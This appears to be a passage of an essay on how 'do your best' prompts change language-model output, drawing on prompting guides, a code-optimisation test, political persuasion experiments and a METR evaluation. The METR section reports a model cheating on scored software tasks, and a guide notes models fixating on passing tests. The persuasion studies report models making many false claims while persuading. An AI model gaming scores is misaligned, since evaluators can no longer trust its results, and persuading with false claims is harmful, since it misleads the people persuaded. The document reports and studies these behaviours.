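Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users who want "above and beyond" behaviour to ask for it explicitly. Its example expands "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request for as many relevant features as possible and the sentence "Go beyond the basics to create a fully-featured implementation." These additions ask mainly for quantity. An earlier Anthropic guide warned customers that Claude 4 models might need to be told explicitly to do things that previous models did without being asked. Training therefore seems able to strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to go beyond the request.

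OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests prompts that tell the model to finish the job, and doesn't recommend asking for the best possible answer. One prompt tells the model not to settle for a "helpful enough" solution, and another tells it to persist until it reaches the user's goal, except where an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also suggests ways to limit the work, such as telling the model not to write tests for small, reversible changes.

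OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, recommends describing what a good result looks like. OpenAI also advises users to define success criteria and stopping rules for long tasks. With such a prompt, the model can stop once its work meets the criteria, whereas a request for the "best possible" result gives it no stopping point.

The advice treats a prompt as a goal for the model to pursue, which fits the account of reward training. But the guides give almost no measurements, so they mainly show what the companies have noticed in their own models.

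### "Write better code"

Woolf (2025), a data scientist, tested a minimal request for improvement. He asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, picks out those whose digits add to 30, and returns the difference between the smallest and largest. Then he replied "write better code" four times.

In a second conversation, he began by defining "fully optimized" code as including efficient use of time and memory, parallel processing where suitable, and no unnecessary code. He also asked the model to plan its optimisations first. In each of the next three requests, he told the model that its code still fell short and that it had been fined $100. The table gives speeds as multiples of the first program's, which took 657 milliseconds.

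| Round | Speed, "write better code" | Faults and additions | Speed, explicit definition | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | None | 59 | None reported |
| 1 | 2.7 | Code reorganised into a class | 9.1 | Wrong digit sums |
| 2 | 5.1 | Crashed until Woolf repaired it | 65 | Wrong digit sums, and one setting that Woolf had to change |
| 3 | 4.1 | Longer code, no important improvement | 100 | Wrong digit sums, and an error that Woolf had to repair |
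| 4 | 100 | Performance logging, shutdown handling and a formatted results table, none of them requested | 95 | Correct after Woolf asked for a fix to the digit sums and kept his own repair |

Simply asking for better code improved it, even though the model never saw the measured speeds. The model could evidently recognise some improvements without an outside scorer. However, two of the seven requests made the code slower.

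Woolf compares the additions in the last round to a 2023 fad in which people repeatedly asked ChatGPT to make a picture "more" of something, and every picture eventually turned cosmic. The equivalent in code was what the model called "enterprise-level features". The explicit definition ruled out unnecessary code, and the resulting program was far shorter and equally fast.

The explicit requests led to a more serious fault. From the first round, the model added up the digits of each number in hexadecimal (base 16), a shortcut that suits computers but solves a different problem. A correct program will almost always return 95,931 (99,930 minus 3,999). The hexadecimal version will almost always return 99,735, because it accepts 255 and 99,990. The fastest program in the second conversation, at 100 times the original speed, had this fault, so anyone who ranked the programs by speed alone would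 have chosen an incorrect one.

A good programmer could have produced any of the results. The largest gains came from well-known methods, such as a library that compiles Python into faster machine code. Woolf was surprised that the model never removed duplicates, although a million numbers drawn from 100,000 possible values must include at least 900,000 repeats. He ran one conversation of each kind, with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the test is better evidence that such results are possible than of how common they are.

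### "Be as persuasive as you can"

Researchers can test persuasion on a much larger scale, because they can measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can". The others specified a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or providing facts and evidence.

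On a 100-point scale, the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points on average, and the prompt for facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. Some strategies, including moral appeals, did worse than the basic prompt. If "as persuasive as you can" had made the models try as hard as they could to persuade, they should have found the factual strategy themselves. Asking for facts and evidence worked better than asking for maximum persuasion, much as AlphaCode's topic labels could be more useful than "CORRECT SOLUTION".

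The factual strategy also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts, which implies at least nine false claims per conversation instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

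The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

They also tried two ways of training models to persuade, one based on imitation and the other on pursuing a score. The first trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but had no significant effect on persuasion. The second used a reward model to choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2.

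With 12 candidates, the density ratio for one reply is at most 12. Over seven turns, the average length of a conversation, the maximum rises to 12⁷, or about 36 million, so the whole conversation can end up far from the model's usual behaviour.

Ordinary post-training had a larger effect than any of the prompts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about the same size as the August 2024 version, but it moved opinions 3.5 points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

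### Against debating champions

Those experiments compared models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of human persuaders. All the models received the prompt for facts and evidence. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions on British policy questions, relative to a non-political chat, and how much further the models moved them.

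| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 earlier conversations, and a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international contests; chose the topics and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
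| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament is close to a human quantilizer. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of its entrants, so a 0.1-quantilizer choosing persuaders from the entrants would move opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 13 for the models.

No individual persuader matched the models either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in the same two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a less than one in 1,000 chance that a new persuader from any of the groups they analysed would beat the models. These comparisons use averages over many conversations, so a single conversation with a person may well change someone's mind more than a typical one with a model.

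The speed and length of the models' replies best explain their lead. The models wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

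At human speed, the models' training and prompt together were enough to match the best human group. Writing faster and at greater length let them surpass it. The prompt probably also mattered here, because it led the models to use that speed to give facts. In the earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o made far fewer claims under other prompts, although it could write just as fast. But the 2026 experiments never removed the prompt for facts or tested a request for the "best" argument, so they can't show how much the wording contributed. They also limited speed and length together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

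In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. The researchers didn't slow the model down in this experiment, so its speed may explain the result.

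When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations remained after about four and a half months.

### Scores that nobody intended

In the persuasion experiments, the models pursued the goal the researchers had set, but reward-trained agents sometimes pursue a score in ways the task's rules forbid. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

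The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gives 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its own account of the model.

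These results show an agent pursuing scores in ways its testers didn't intend, but they don't show that a request for high quality caused it. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't compare prompts with and without such a request. People cheat on tests too, so this conduct isn't entirely outside the human range. But rewards can make it much more common in models than it is among people, which could undermine the quantile reading.

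Asking for quality might even reduce cheating. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude can focus too much on making tests pass. It suggests asking for "a high-quality, general-purpose solution" and explaining that the tests are there to check the work, not to define it. This prompt asks for quality that a test score can miss, whereas "get the best possible score" would make the score the goal again.

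### Longer, ordinary work

Requests for more effort often have much less dramatic results. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model already writes longer answers and documents than its predecessors and sometimes adds steps nobody requested. Telling it to double-check its work adds cost without improving the results. For Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic advises cutting back older prompts that pushed for thoroughness, because these models may overreact to them. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also tend to create extra files and build in flexibility the user didn't ask for. This extra work is of a familiar kind, like Woolf's unrequested logging and the longer answers that detailed expert roles produce.

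Prompt wording may also affect effort less than it once did. Many current models have a separate effort setting that users can change without editing the prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above, telling the model to answer directly didn't stop it from reasoning first. General encouragement can still help, since Anthropic reports that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a user's detailed plan. None of these observations comes with published figures, but the companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, which makes the reports of wasted effort more credible.

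Even a direct request for unusual work can produce another standard answer. In a prompt it offers for website design, Anthropic tells the model that it tends towards generic, "on distribution" results, asks for distinctive work that will surprise and delight, and lists clichés to avoid, such as purple gradients on white backgrounds. Anthropic also has to warn the model that it still tends to settle on the same choices across designs, such as the typeface Space Grotesk.
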